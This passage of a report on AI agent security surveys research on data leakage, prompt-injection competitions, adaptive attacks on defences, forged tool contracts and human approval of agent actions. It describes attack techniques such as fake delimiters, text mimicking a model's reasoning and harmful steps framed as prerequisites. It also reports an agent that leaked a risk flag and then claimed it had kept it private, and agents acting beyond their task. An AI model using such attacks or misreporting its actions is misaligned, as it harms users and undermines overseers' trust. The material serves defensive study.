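Agents also go beyond their task when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The rules may allow both the supplier and the amount, but nobody asked the agent to sign a new contract.

Singapore's and Korea's AI safety institutes tested how often agents mishandle data in ordinary office work. For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, published in June 2026, Baek, Noh and colleagues designed twelve tasks, six at each institute, none of which contained an injection. The tasks included welcoming new employees, handling refunds and writing public help pages from internal records.

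Each institute built its own test environment and ran all twelve tasks in it ten times with each of the same three unnamed models. The agents used MCP servers for email, files, databases and other tools, and the researchers deliberately left irrelevant and sensitive data where the agents could access it. A fourth model played the user and judged each run against yes-or-no criteria for correct work and safe handling of data. When people rechecked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's.

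Of the 720 runs, 17 exceeded the length limit and did not count. Only 189 of the other 703, or 27%, met every correctness and safety criterion. The share ranged from 15.0% to 58.3%, depending on the model, the environment and which institute's tasks the model was doing. The next table shows the share of runs that met every applicable safety criterion.

| Environment and tasks | Model A | Model B | Model C |
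|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's environment, Singapore's tasks | 51.7% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Singapore's environment, Korea's tasks | 46.4% | 60.0% | 36.5% |
| Korea's environment, Singapore's tasks | 56.7% | 98.3% | 47.5% |
| Korea's environment, Korea's tasks | 40.0% | 52.9% | 38.0% |

Agents often did the work well but leaked data while doing it. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and wanted to know the supplier and its prices, which the agent was not supposed to reveal. In Singapore's environment, Models A and C met every correctness criterion in this task, but none of their runs was fully safe. In another task, agents moved settings from a private code repository to a public one. In Korea's environment, Models A and B made no correctness errors in this task, but no model was fully safe in more than 10% of its runs.

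Knowing a rule didn't guarantee that an agent would follow it. One agent noted that it must not tell a customer about an internal risk flag, sent the customer the flag anyway, and then reported that it had kept the flag private.

Narrower access would have prevented some of these leaks. An agent that never receives supplier prices can't reveal them. In the welcome-email task, agents sometimes guessed an email address instead of looking it up, and a tool with fixed recipients would have prevented that. But in a meeting task, the agent had to email both colleagues and an outside company about notes that mentioned suing that company. It needed access to the notes and to both sets of recipients, so it could avoid a leak only by choosing correctly what to tell each.

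Baek and colleagues didn't test the same agents with less access, so their results don't show how much limiting access would help. Model B's lead on Singapore's tasks also shows the choice of model matters. But even Model B mishandled data in at least 40% of its runs on Korea's tasks, with no attacker involved.

### Lost usefulness and unapproved tools

The main objection to these limits is that they remove much of what people want agents for. A doctor who wants to know which patients on a certain drug are overdue for a blood test can't ask an assistant that sees one patient at a time. The hospital could provide a second assistant that searches every record but reads no outside letters and can't send anything. This assistant would be safe under the Rule of Two, but the doctor would have to write and send the reminders separately. People also rarely choose limits for themselves, as the low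 use of GitHub's read-only mode shows.

Staff who find the approved assistant too restricted may turn to other tools. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push users towards "less governed alternatives". OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in this argument, but the NCSC has a similar concern about "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from 'shadow AI'* reports the agency's explanation that approved tools often don't meet people's needs, or the policies are unclear or too restrictive.

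Surveys suggest that employees commonly use unapproved AI tools. Microsoft found in October 2025 that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, according to CMS's *Shadow AI* (2026). A Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees, reported in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, put the figure at 59%, and at 93% among executives and senior managers. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) gives a lower figure of 27% for government professionals. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* cites a Nuffield Trust study in which 28% of family doctors surveyed used AI tools in their clinical work, and 11% used public ones.

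These figures are weak evidence against limiting agents. They cover AI tools of every kind, and pasting a paragraph into a chatbot is very different from connecting an agent to a company's systems. None of the surveys compares workplaces with strict limits to workplaces with loose ones. Some of the people surveyed may have had no approved tool, in which case a restricted assistant would be an improvement.

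The objection still matters for how an organisation introduces limits. A ban on every sensitive use, as in the joint guidance, leaves doctors who already use AI without an approved alternative. The hospital can instead approve a narrow assistant for the most common jobs and add access as it gains evidence that the limits work. OpenAI also recommends telling operators which limit blocked a task and what would justify an exception.

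The hospital can also make unapproved tools less dangerous by setting its record system to refuse connections from applications it hasn't registered. A doctor who pastes a note into a public chatbot discloses only that note, but an unapproved agent with the doctor's login could fetch every record the doctor can open. Refusing unregistered applications won't stop an agent that works through the doctor's open browser.

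## Why leading models are still hijacked, and whether low rates are enough

A hospital that shows its assistant only one patient's record at a time loses some of the functions its doctors wanted. The hospital could drop that limit if it trusted the model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in a letter. Leading models now ignore nearly all the injections in standard tests. People who would rely on the model's training and people who would restrict the agent mainly disagree about whether that is good enough to protect sensitive records.

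### Why some attacks keep working

The markers that separate a user's request from a letter containing injected instructions are only learned cues. The model's response also depends on everything else in its context, including how official the text sounds.

An attacker can also imitate the cues. The software that assembles the context can remove real markers from a support ticket, but it can't remove everything that resembles one. In a large public competition, fake delimiters worked better than most strategies against Claude and GPT models. The most successful strategy overall was to write text that looked like the model's own reasoning.

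Useful agents also have to act on some of what they read, and successful injections often resemble legitimate requests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found attacks that presented the harmful step as a prerequisite for the user's task. Reminding the model of that task didn't help, because the attack appeared to serve it.

Finally, attackers can search for wording that works. A developer can measure how often known attacks hijack an agent on average, but an attacker wants the text most likely to succeed. A low average is weak evidence that no text has a high success rate, because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them worked, there would still be 10⁴⁰⁰ working attacks. Training can make them harder to find, so the practical question is how much effort an attacker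 needs to find one.

### The public competition

Gray Swan ran a three-week competition in late 2025 to see how well people could find such attacks. It worked with several model developers, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

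Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved tool use, 15 coding and 8 control of a computer's screen. Each began with a prepared conversation in which a user had asked for something ordinary. The attacker filled in one blank, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. In one scenario, the user asked which emails were urgent, and the attacker had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

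An attack also had to stay hidden. In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the agent's final answer revealed the attack. Users often see only that answer, so a concealed attack could go unnoticed for a long time.

The concealment rule makes the published success rates lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the concealment check in about 53% of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, 0.5%, but it passed the check in only 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2% of attempts. A payment to a thief is still a loss if the agent mentions it afterwards, although the company has a better chance of reversing it.

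Participants hijacked every model at least once. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 main scenarios, which exclude four from a trial round, and against Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.82% of attempts), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%). More capable models tended to be slightly harder to hijack, but the correlation was not statistically significant. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

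#### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, the easiest target in the reruns, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who has beaten the strongest model can therefore probably reuse the attack on others, but practising on a weak open model is poor preparation for attacking a strong one.

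Some attacks also worked in different situations with only small changes. One participant wrote 63 versions of a text that told the model it was in a simulation and offered it a fake control panel. Together, these versions succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

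#### How realistic the competition was

Participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They saw the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew which tool call they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked developers to turn off the separate classifiers and filters that some normally run alongside their models, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as upper bounds for attacks of this kind.

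In other ways the test was less demanding than reality. The attacker controlled one piece of text and the agent had one turn, so nobody could plant a follow-up based on the agent's response. The researchers also counted every attempt, including those by beginners, so an expert's success rate could be much higher than the average.

### Later rounds and a bug bounty

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on AI developer Reflection's first open-weight model, lists further rounds of the competition in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In September Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the benchmark that grew out of the competition.

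The newest contest, Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Black, comes closer to real conditions. It opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Reflection describes it as a bug bounty on production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and coordinates its tools in real products. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that every model in Gray Swan's public contests now has its guardrails on. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November, but Gray Swan has not yet published results.

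Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models have become substantially more robust since the company's first contest in September 2024. At that time, skilled participants could usually get even the best-protected models to break their rules within about a day. He also said that attacking agents takes more technical expertise than attacking chatbots, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. That should discourage some criminals, but it also means fewer people are looking for weaknesses in public, so a contest with few successes would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

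### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A benchmark of old attacks can show only that a defence stops those attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, studied how 12 published defences would perform against someone trying to defeat them. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others were against jailbreaks.

Their automated attacks worked in a loop. A program proposed several wordings, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best wordings to write the next set. In one version, a language model rewrote the most successful candidates. In another, the attacking model also learned from its scores through reinforcement learning. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

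The table shows the highest success rates they report for automated attacks on some of the prompt injection defences. The tests used different benchmarks, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
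| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 95% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Against MELON, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence. It succeeded 95% of the time when it was given the design, because it could then produce instructions that applied only in the real run.

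On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Hundreds of people contributed, though, and one attacker working alone might have failed in many cases.

These attackers had plenty of computing power and useful feedback, including the detectors' confidence scores. Somebody who posts a letter containing an injection to a hospital may never learn what happened to it. The study therefore shows that attackers with these advantages can defeat the defences, but not how often the defences would fail in use. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can still block unsophisticated attacks.

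The study also doesn't rule out training as a defense. MetaSecAlign's developers had trained it on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that in earlier work on image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when researchers generated new attacks against the model during training, and even then it protected only against similar attacks. Leading developers now train language models in roughly this way.

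#### What later tests found

Anthropic cites the study in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as a reason to use adaptive attackers. In one example of the problem from the card, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had a 0% attack success rate on a computer-use test, even against an adaptive attacker. A stronger attacker supplied by Gray Swan then succeeded against the same model in 28.0% of single attempts, and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

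Reflection's tests of its Beam model show a similar contrast. The company first planted one fixed message, disguised as coming from the user, in two sets of office-style tasks. The attack succeeded in 3.1% of runs on one set and 3.6% on the other. Adding a short warning about injections to the developer's instructions cut these rates to 0.3% and zero. Two other models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, had rates of 0.1% or less even without the warning.

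Gray Swan then tested Beam with its automated attacker, Shade, which could make up to 200 attempts on each of 85 recorded agent sessions. Reflection reports that individual attempts rarely succeeded, but that persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. This summary combines several kinds of test, including prompt injection. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so an attacker trained against Beam might do better.

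### From one attempt to many

A rate that looks small for one attempt can become large when the attacker keeps trying. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At *p* = 0.5%, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the competition, 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

However, measured results don't follow this formula. The table compares the formula with figures from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, published in early 2026. Anthropic has since replaced the models tested, but few developers publish both the single-attempt rate and the rate after 200 attempts.

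| Test | One attempt | Scenarios beaten within 200 attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use, stronger attacker | 17.8% | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| The same, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, original attacker, no extended thinking | 0.29% | 7.14% | 44% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, original attacker, no extended thinking | 0.71% | 28.6% | 76% |
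| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |

The formula is wrong because scenarios differ. Some give way easily, while others resist attempt after attempt. If scenario *i* has its own success rate *p*ᵢ and there are *m* scenarios, the share an attacker should beat is

(1/*m*) Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

This is never higher than what the simple formula gives for the average rate, and it can be much lower. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 matches 11 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests had 14 scenarios. If attacks never succeeded in three scenarios and succeeded about 23% of the time in each of the other 11, the average would still be 17.8%, and the attacker would succeed at least once in almost exactly 78.6% of the scenarios.

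The competition shows the same pattern with human attackers. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, participants should have beaten it in about 30 scenarios, but they beat it in 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, since participants could choose which scenarios to attack.

#### Why the average can mislead a company

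Persistence achieves less than the simple formula predicts, but the average covers 14 scenarios, and a company may run just one without knowing whether it is weak. Against the original attacker, Opus 4.6 apparently failed in only one of the 14. For the average to be 0.29%, the attack success rate in that scenario must have been about 4%. At that rate, at least one of 200 attempts is almost certain to succeed, so the low average would have given a company with that set-up very little protection.

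Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran such attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had first worked on, at least half worked again. An attacker might need hundreds of attempts to find a text that works, but its success rate against the next victim with a similar set-up is closer to 50% than to 0.5%. Once somebody reports the text, the developer can train the model against it, so its value to the attacker depends on how long it stays secret.

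Anthropic adds that its computer-use test favoured the attacker. The attacker had practised against Claude, the agent could always find the injection, and the scenarios were simpler than real work, so rates in real deployments would probably be lower. The models have also improved. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of a later Anthropic card, gives Claude Mythos Preview a rate of about 0.4% for a single attempt in computer use.

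### Attacks outside the laboratory

Some writers call the hijacking of agents "agentjacking". Reports of agentjacking may describe a researcher's demonstration, a criminal's attempt or a loss, and only a loss shows that an attack has worked on a real victim.

Demonstrations on widely used products are easy to find. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that a researcher had made the AI assistant Grok leak users' chats and other personal information, days after a similar attack extracted a password from Microsoft 365 Copilot. These attacks are stronger evidence than tests in a simulated office because they worked on real products, but they don't show that anyone else used the same methods.

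There is also good evidence that criminals are trying to hijack agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that Barracuda, another security company, had found that some phishing emails now carry instructions for an AI assistant alongside the message for its user. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. But finding planted text on a website doesn't establish that any agent obeyed it.

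Known harm from prompt injection seems limited so far. In August, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, kept prompt injection at the top of its list for language model applications. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) contrasts this ranking with the limited number of incidents.

There are several possible explanations. Attacks may usually fail, which would support relying on trained models. Criminals may still find ordinary phishing easier, or too few agents may have access to anything worth stealing, in which case incidents could rise quickly without any change in the models. Victims may also not notice that they were attacked. The competition casts some doubt on this last explanation, because even skilled participants hid only about a quarter to a half of the harmful actions they caused on the models with published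 figures. If real hijackings were common, some should have been visible in the agents' answers, but people may not be reading those answers when an agent works in the background.

### Two readings of the evidence

People who think low rates can be enough point out that the rates have fallen quickly, while the tests have become harder. In most of those tests, the attacker can see the conversation, make hundreds of attempts, or both. Companies already give sensitive access to employees, who can be fooled by a good phishing email. On this view, a model only has to be about as reliable as the person who would otherwise do the job.

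The comparison with employees is fair for a single mistake, but it leaves out that attackers can reuse an injection. A phishing email that fools one accountant won't fool every accountant at once, whereas an injection that hijacks one copy of a model might hijack every copy at once.

Sceptics give more weight to how models and defences perform against stronger attackers. Participants beat every model in the competition, most of the defences in Nasr and colleagues' study failed more than 90% of the time, and Opus 4.5 went from a perfect score to failing in most scenarios when Gray Swan improved its attacker. A published rate may therefore mostly reflect the attackers who have tried so far. A drop from 5% to 0.5% is a real improvement, but it doesn't show how often a better attacker would succeed.

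Both readings are partly right because they concern different attackers. Somebody who hides a single text on a website and waits gets little feedback and can't choose which agents will read it. For a company facing such attackers, the expected number of hijackings per year is

*N* × *π* × *q*

where *N* is the number of items its agent reads, *π* is the share that contain an attack and *q* is the chance that an attack succeeds. If an agent reads two million items a year, one in 10,000 is hostile and *q* is 0.5%, the company should expect one hijacking a year. At 0.05%, it should expect one every ten years. That might be perfectly acceptable for an agent that can issue a $50 refund, but not for one that can export 40,000 patient records.

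A determined attacker who wants one hospital's records can buy access to the same model, build a copy of the assistant and test injections privately until one works. The hospital may then see only the final attempt. The average success rate is a poor guide to whether that attempt will succeed, so the hospital needs to know how much work an attacker must do to prepare it.

### What would settle the question

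For untargeted attacks, we still lack values of *π* and *q* from real use. Researchers have started to study *π*. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026), presented in September 2026, examines how common injections are on web pages and what they are meant to do. To estimate *q*, somebody independent would have to examine the records of many working agents, count the hostile texts the agents read and check which ones led to an action the user hadn't wanted. The check would have to cover tool calls, since a hijacked agent's final answer may hide what happened. Laboratory tests can't replace these records, which companies may be reluctant to share.

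For targeted attacks, the useful measurement is how much time and money it takes to break a particular deployment. Testing laboratories rate burglary-resistant safes by how many minutes an expert with tools needs to get in. Evaluators could do the same for agents by giving skilled attackers full knowledge of the product, leaving its safeguards on and recording the time and money each spends to achieve a first success. They should report the result for each scenario, not only the average, and then test how well each successful attack works on other customers' set-ups. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time, which could also help separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

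A trained model could reasonably guard access to sensitive tools and data if breaking a typical deployment cost an attacker far more than they could gain, even by reusing the attack on other victims. Indirect Prompt Injection Black could help show whether this is the case if Gray Swan publishes the number of attempts and the effort behind each success, as well as the total number of successes.

Very low rates will remain hard to establish. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, an evaluator would need about 300,000 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, which is more than the total made in the 2025 competition. An automated attacker could make that many, but its attempts would resemble each other and so provide much less evidence than independent ones. They also wouldn't cover attack methods invented after the test.

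## Whether rules or people can recognise an injected action

A hospital that can't rely on its model to resist a determined attacker needs another way to stop the attacker's tool calls, such as rules that ordinary software enforces or a person who approves the agent's actions. An injected call can be identical to one the user wanted, so both approaches need information that the call doesn't contain.

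In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to a mismatch between trust and authorisation. A system usually grants an agent its permissions once and keeps them fixed while the agent works, even though how far anyone should trust the agent changes with everything it reads. An agent with permission to read email might summarise meeting notes, then read a hostile message and use the same permission to collect password reset links.

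The survey also argues that no program can check every agent in advance. Suppose an agent runs another program and deletes the whole disk if that program ever finishes. To decide whether the agent is safe, a checker would have to determine whether the program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

The proof shows that perfect prediction is impossible, but a rule doesn't have to predict anything. Software that refuses every command to delete the disk makes this agent harmless without determining whether the program finishes. Calls that the user sometimes wants are harder to handle.

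For those, Shi, Du and colleagues propose comparing trust with risk before each action:

score = (*T*(beliefs) × *T*(intent)) / max(*r*(confidentiality), *r*(irreversibility), *r*(scope))

Each action's score is a trust rating divided by a risk rating. The trust rating covers what the agent has read and the tools it plans to use. The risk rating is the highest of three risks: exposing secrets, doing something permanent and affecting many systems. The software carries out an action that scores high, asks a person about one that scores in the middle and refuses one that scores low. If a stranger's ticket has cut trust to 0.2, opening a public help page, with a risk of 0.1, scores 2, while emailing customer records, with a risk of 0.9, scores about 0.2.

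That ordering is sensible, but somebody has to choose the numbers, and the survey's worked example uses rough estimates. Also, once the agent has read the ticket, the email gets the same low score whether the request came from the manager or the ticket.

### What a rule needs to know

To recognise injected actions more reliably, a rule needs the user's task, the source of each argument and an accurate description of what each tool does. The user's request supplies the task, but someone has to turn it into limits. Systems such as CaMeL track where arguments came from. Normally, the tool's developer writes its description and nobody checks it against the code.

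Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, show how much can depend on that account. They had earlier designed a gate that hides dangerous tools from the model, much as Uppala's proxy does. Each tool has a contract listing what it needs before it can run, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. The gate finds the most efficient sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal, and shows the model only the next tool. It withholds any high-risk tool that lacks authorisation.

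The gate's only information about the tools comes from their contracts, so an attacker can forge a contract instead of manipulating the model. If the task is to summarise an email, an attacker who wants to expose the email-sending tool has to claim that it can run immediately and that it produces the summary, which makes it look like the shortest route. Relabelling the tool as low-risk isn't enough, because sending an email isn't a step towards a summary. Forging both claims exposed all eight high-risk tools in the test, while changing only the risk label or only the required authorisation exposed at most a quarter of them.

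Iyer and Babu's remedy, ContractGuard, adds three checks. It rejects contracts without a trusted signature, compares the rest with a trusted reference copy, and discards any effect of a running tool that the tool's contract didn't declare. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the agent called the forbidden tool) as the checks are added one at a time.

| Attack | No checks | Signatures | Plus reference copy | Plus runtime check |
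|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged shortcut | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Signed contract that claims too much authority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Honest contract, but the tool behaves differently | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

They also tried every combination of forgeries in their model, 256 for each tool. With only one or two of the three checks, some combination always worked on seven of the eight tools; the task could legitimately authorise the eighth. With all three checks, no combination worked. The search exposed a flaw in an earlier version that let an attacker succeed by keeping a trusted signature and emptying the list of required authorisations. In tests with six hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8, no attacks succeeded against the full set of checks either.

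These zeros come from a symbolic simulation with 100 tools and follow from its assumptions, mainly that the reference copy is genuine. If an attacker replaces that copy, ContractGuard will restore the attacker's version. Someone also has to specify what each tool may do. The runtime check acts after the tool has run, so it can stop a false authorisation from unlocking further tools but can't recall an email the tool has sent.

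Iyer and Babu consider this progress because a company can sign and compare a contract but not a model's behaviour. That is fair, but a signature proves only who approved a description, and a developer can sign a false one in good faith.

### How often descriptions are wrong

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 Python servers. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%) and at least one on 35% of servers. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

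Most of the mismatches look like carelessness. The most common kind, at 35.4%, was a description that overstated what the code could do. About a quarter were undeclared side effects, which matter more for security. One tool was described as converting a PDF "locally" but uploaded the file to an outside service. Another, for placing orders on a financial exchange, was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders immediately. A rule that allowed this tool because of the approval step would rely on a safeguard that doesn't exist.

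A language model checked whether each description matched the code, then whether it didn't, and a third prompt settled disagreements. Researchers reviewed 200 flagged tools and 200 passed tools by hand. They found that 96% of the flags were correct and that five of the passed tools had mismatches. If that rate holds for all the tools the system passed, the true share of mismatches among tools with usable descriptions is closer to 13%.

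The count weights little-used and popular servers equally, so it doesn't estimate how often an agent meets a false description. The mismatches were also concentrated, with 183 servers accounting for 60% of them. A company that reviews the code of the few servers it uses could avoid much of the problem.

#### Honest descriptions that leave out the limits

A description can be accurate but incomplete. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what MCP servers can do with files on the user's computer. A local server normally runs with all the user's file permissions, and approving one call does not narrow them.

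Anthropic's Git server had a tool described as adding files to a repository's next commit. It did so without checking that the files were inside the repository. An injection could make the agent add a private key from elsewhere on the disk, and a second, equally ordinary tool would then display the key. Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-27735, in version 2026.1.14.

The researchers confirmed 150 cases by planting fake credentials outside the area each tool needed. Each attack worked without a sandbox, and a sandbox blocked it while still allowing a harmless request. Since a case counted only if the sandbox stopped the attack, the 150 cases don't show how often sandboxes fail. A language model drafted the boundaries, and nobody measured their accuracy.

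The study's larger figure is that 787 of 4,806 servers (16.4%) could handle files although their category didn't suggest it. This figure needs more caution because many programs save files for good reasons. The researchers treat it as a coarse signal of where to look.

### Injected actions that fit the task

An injected action can satisfy each rule separately, even when the account of every tool is correct. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A planted note from a vendor gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then sends to the auditor. The agent may use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the filename is ordinary.

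A rule can catch this only if it has information about what went into the file. The researchers built a monitor that records each file's ancestry and passes it on to new files, much as FIDES does with labels. The monitor then compares that ancestry with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It also has to take into account how the agent made the file, because legitimate totals come from the raw rows too.

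When the software blocked both violations and unknowns, the small model Llama-3.1-8B carried out 6 harmful actions in 120 attacked runs instead of 52. It finished 100 of 120 harmless runs instead of 104. A second small model gave similar results.

The monitor normally caught 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. Without the user's restriction, it caught 37.5% and raised more false alarms. When some events were missing from its records, it caught 64%, and blocking everything unknown reduced the share of harmless work completed to 77%. A company whose agents use other people's servers may well have similar gaps in its records.

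Some injections cause actions that a monitor cannot distinguish from legitimate ones. For example, a hidden sentence in a CV can make a hiring assistant rank one candidate first. Ranking candidates is the assistant's task, and every ranking is a permitted output, so no rule about tools or data would flag the result.

### Who writes the rules and keeps them current

A software company can't write one policy that suits every customer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate someone who books through a specialist travel agency, and it wouldn't satisfy someone who never wants an agent to share those details.

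A review of 21 proposed systems that let users influence the policy found that none fully achieved all three of the designers' goals: little work for the user, a precisely specified policy, and enforcement that always gives the same answer. Six let people write policies in ordinary language, and five others predict the policy from the user's request or the agent's situation. Both approaches save effort, but in many designs a language model then interprets or enforces the policy, which can reintroduce the weakness the policy was meant to remove.

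Policies also go out of date. Only six of the systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Commercial agents did better on this, but Michael and Roesner still found problems when they tried five of them in May and June 2026. Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the tool was set to "Needs approval". Claude Cowork did not let users withdraw access to a folder within an existing session. These products change often, so the details may already be different.

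Even simple rules take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

### Rules that only limit the damage

Defenders of rules can answer most of this by giving up on recognising injections. A rule that caps refunds at $50 doesn't need to know why the agent is issuing one. It needs only to make the worst outcome tolerable:

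greatest loss = limit per action × number of actions before someone checks

If a company caps each refund at $50, a hijacked agent that issues 1,000 refunds overnight could still cost it $50,000, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total.

This approach also reduces dependence on tool descriptions, provided that the limit applies where the action takes effect. If the exchange itself caps the account's spending, the cap holds even though the approval step in the order tool's description doesn't exist. A read-only token from the hospital's record system and a sandbox that blocks the rest of the disk work the same way. A company should prefer these to limits that depend on a third-party server's description being accurate.

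Limiting the damage an agent can do fails when a single permitted action is already too harmful. For example, a cap on the number of emails does not prevent one email from disclosing a patient's diagnosis.

### What people see when they approve

Developers often leave the remaining decisions to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on one line. Some ask only whether to allow the action. These prompts generally leave out what the user originally restricted, where the arguments came from and what the action would change.

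Even an expert can't judge some approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command is routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in the study. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative.

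#### How often users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

In a more direct test, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

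Auto mode's classifier, which replaces these prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Anthropic was making a case for its own feature. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and people might be more careful with their employer's production database. But the command was openly dangerous, and an injection that resembles the task should be harder to spot. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

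#### Whether users notice a hijacked agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an agent has been compromised. They gave 303 participants ordinary jobs, such as choosing a candidate or preparing a medical report, without mentioning security. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

When participants were warned only at the start, 8.6% noticed something, counting those who answered "unsure". A reminder beside every response raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0%. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified an attack, although three-quarters had said beforehand that they were confident they could recognise problems with AI.

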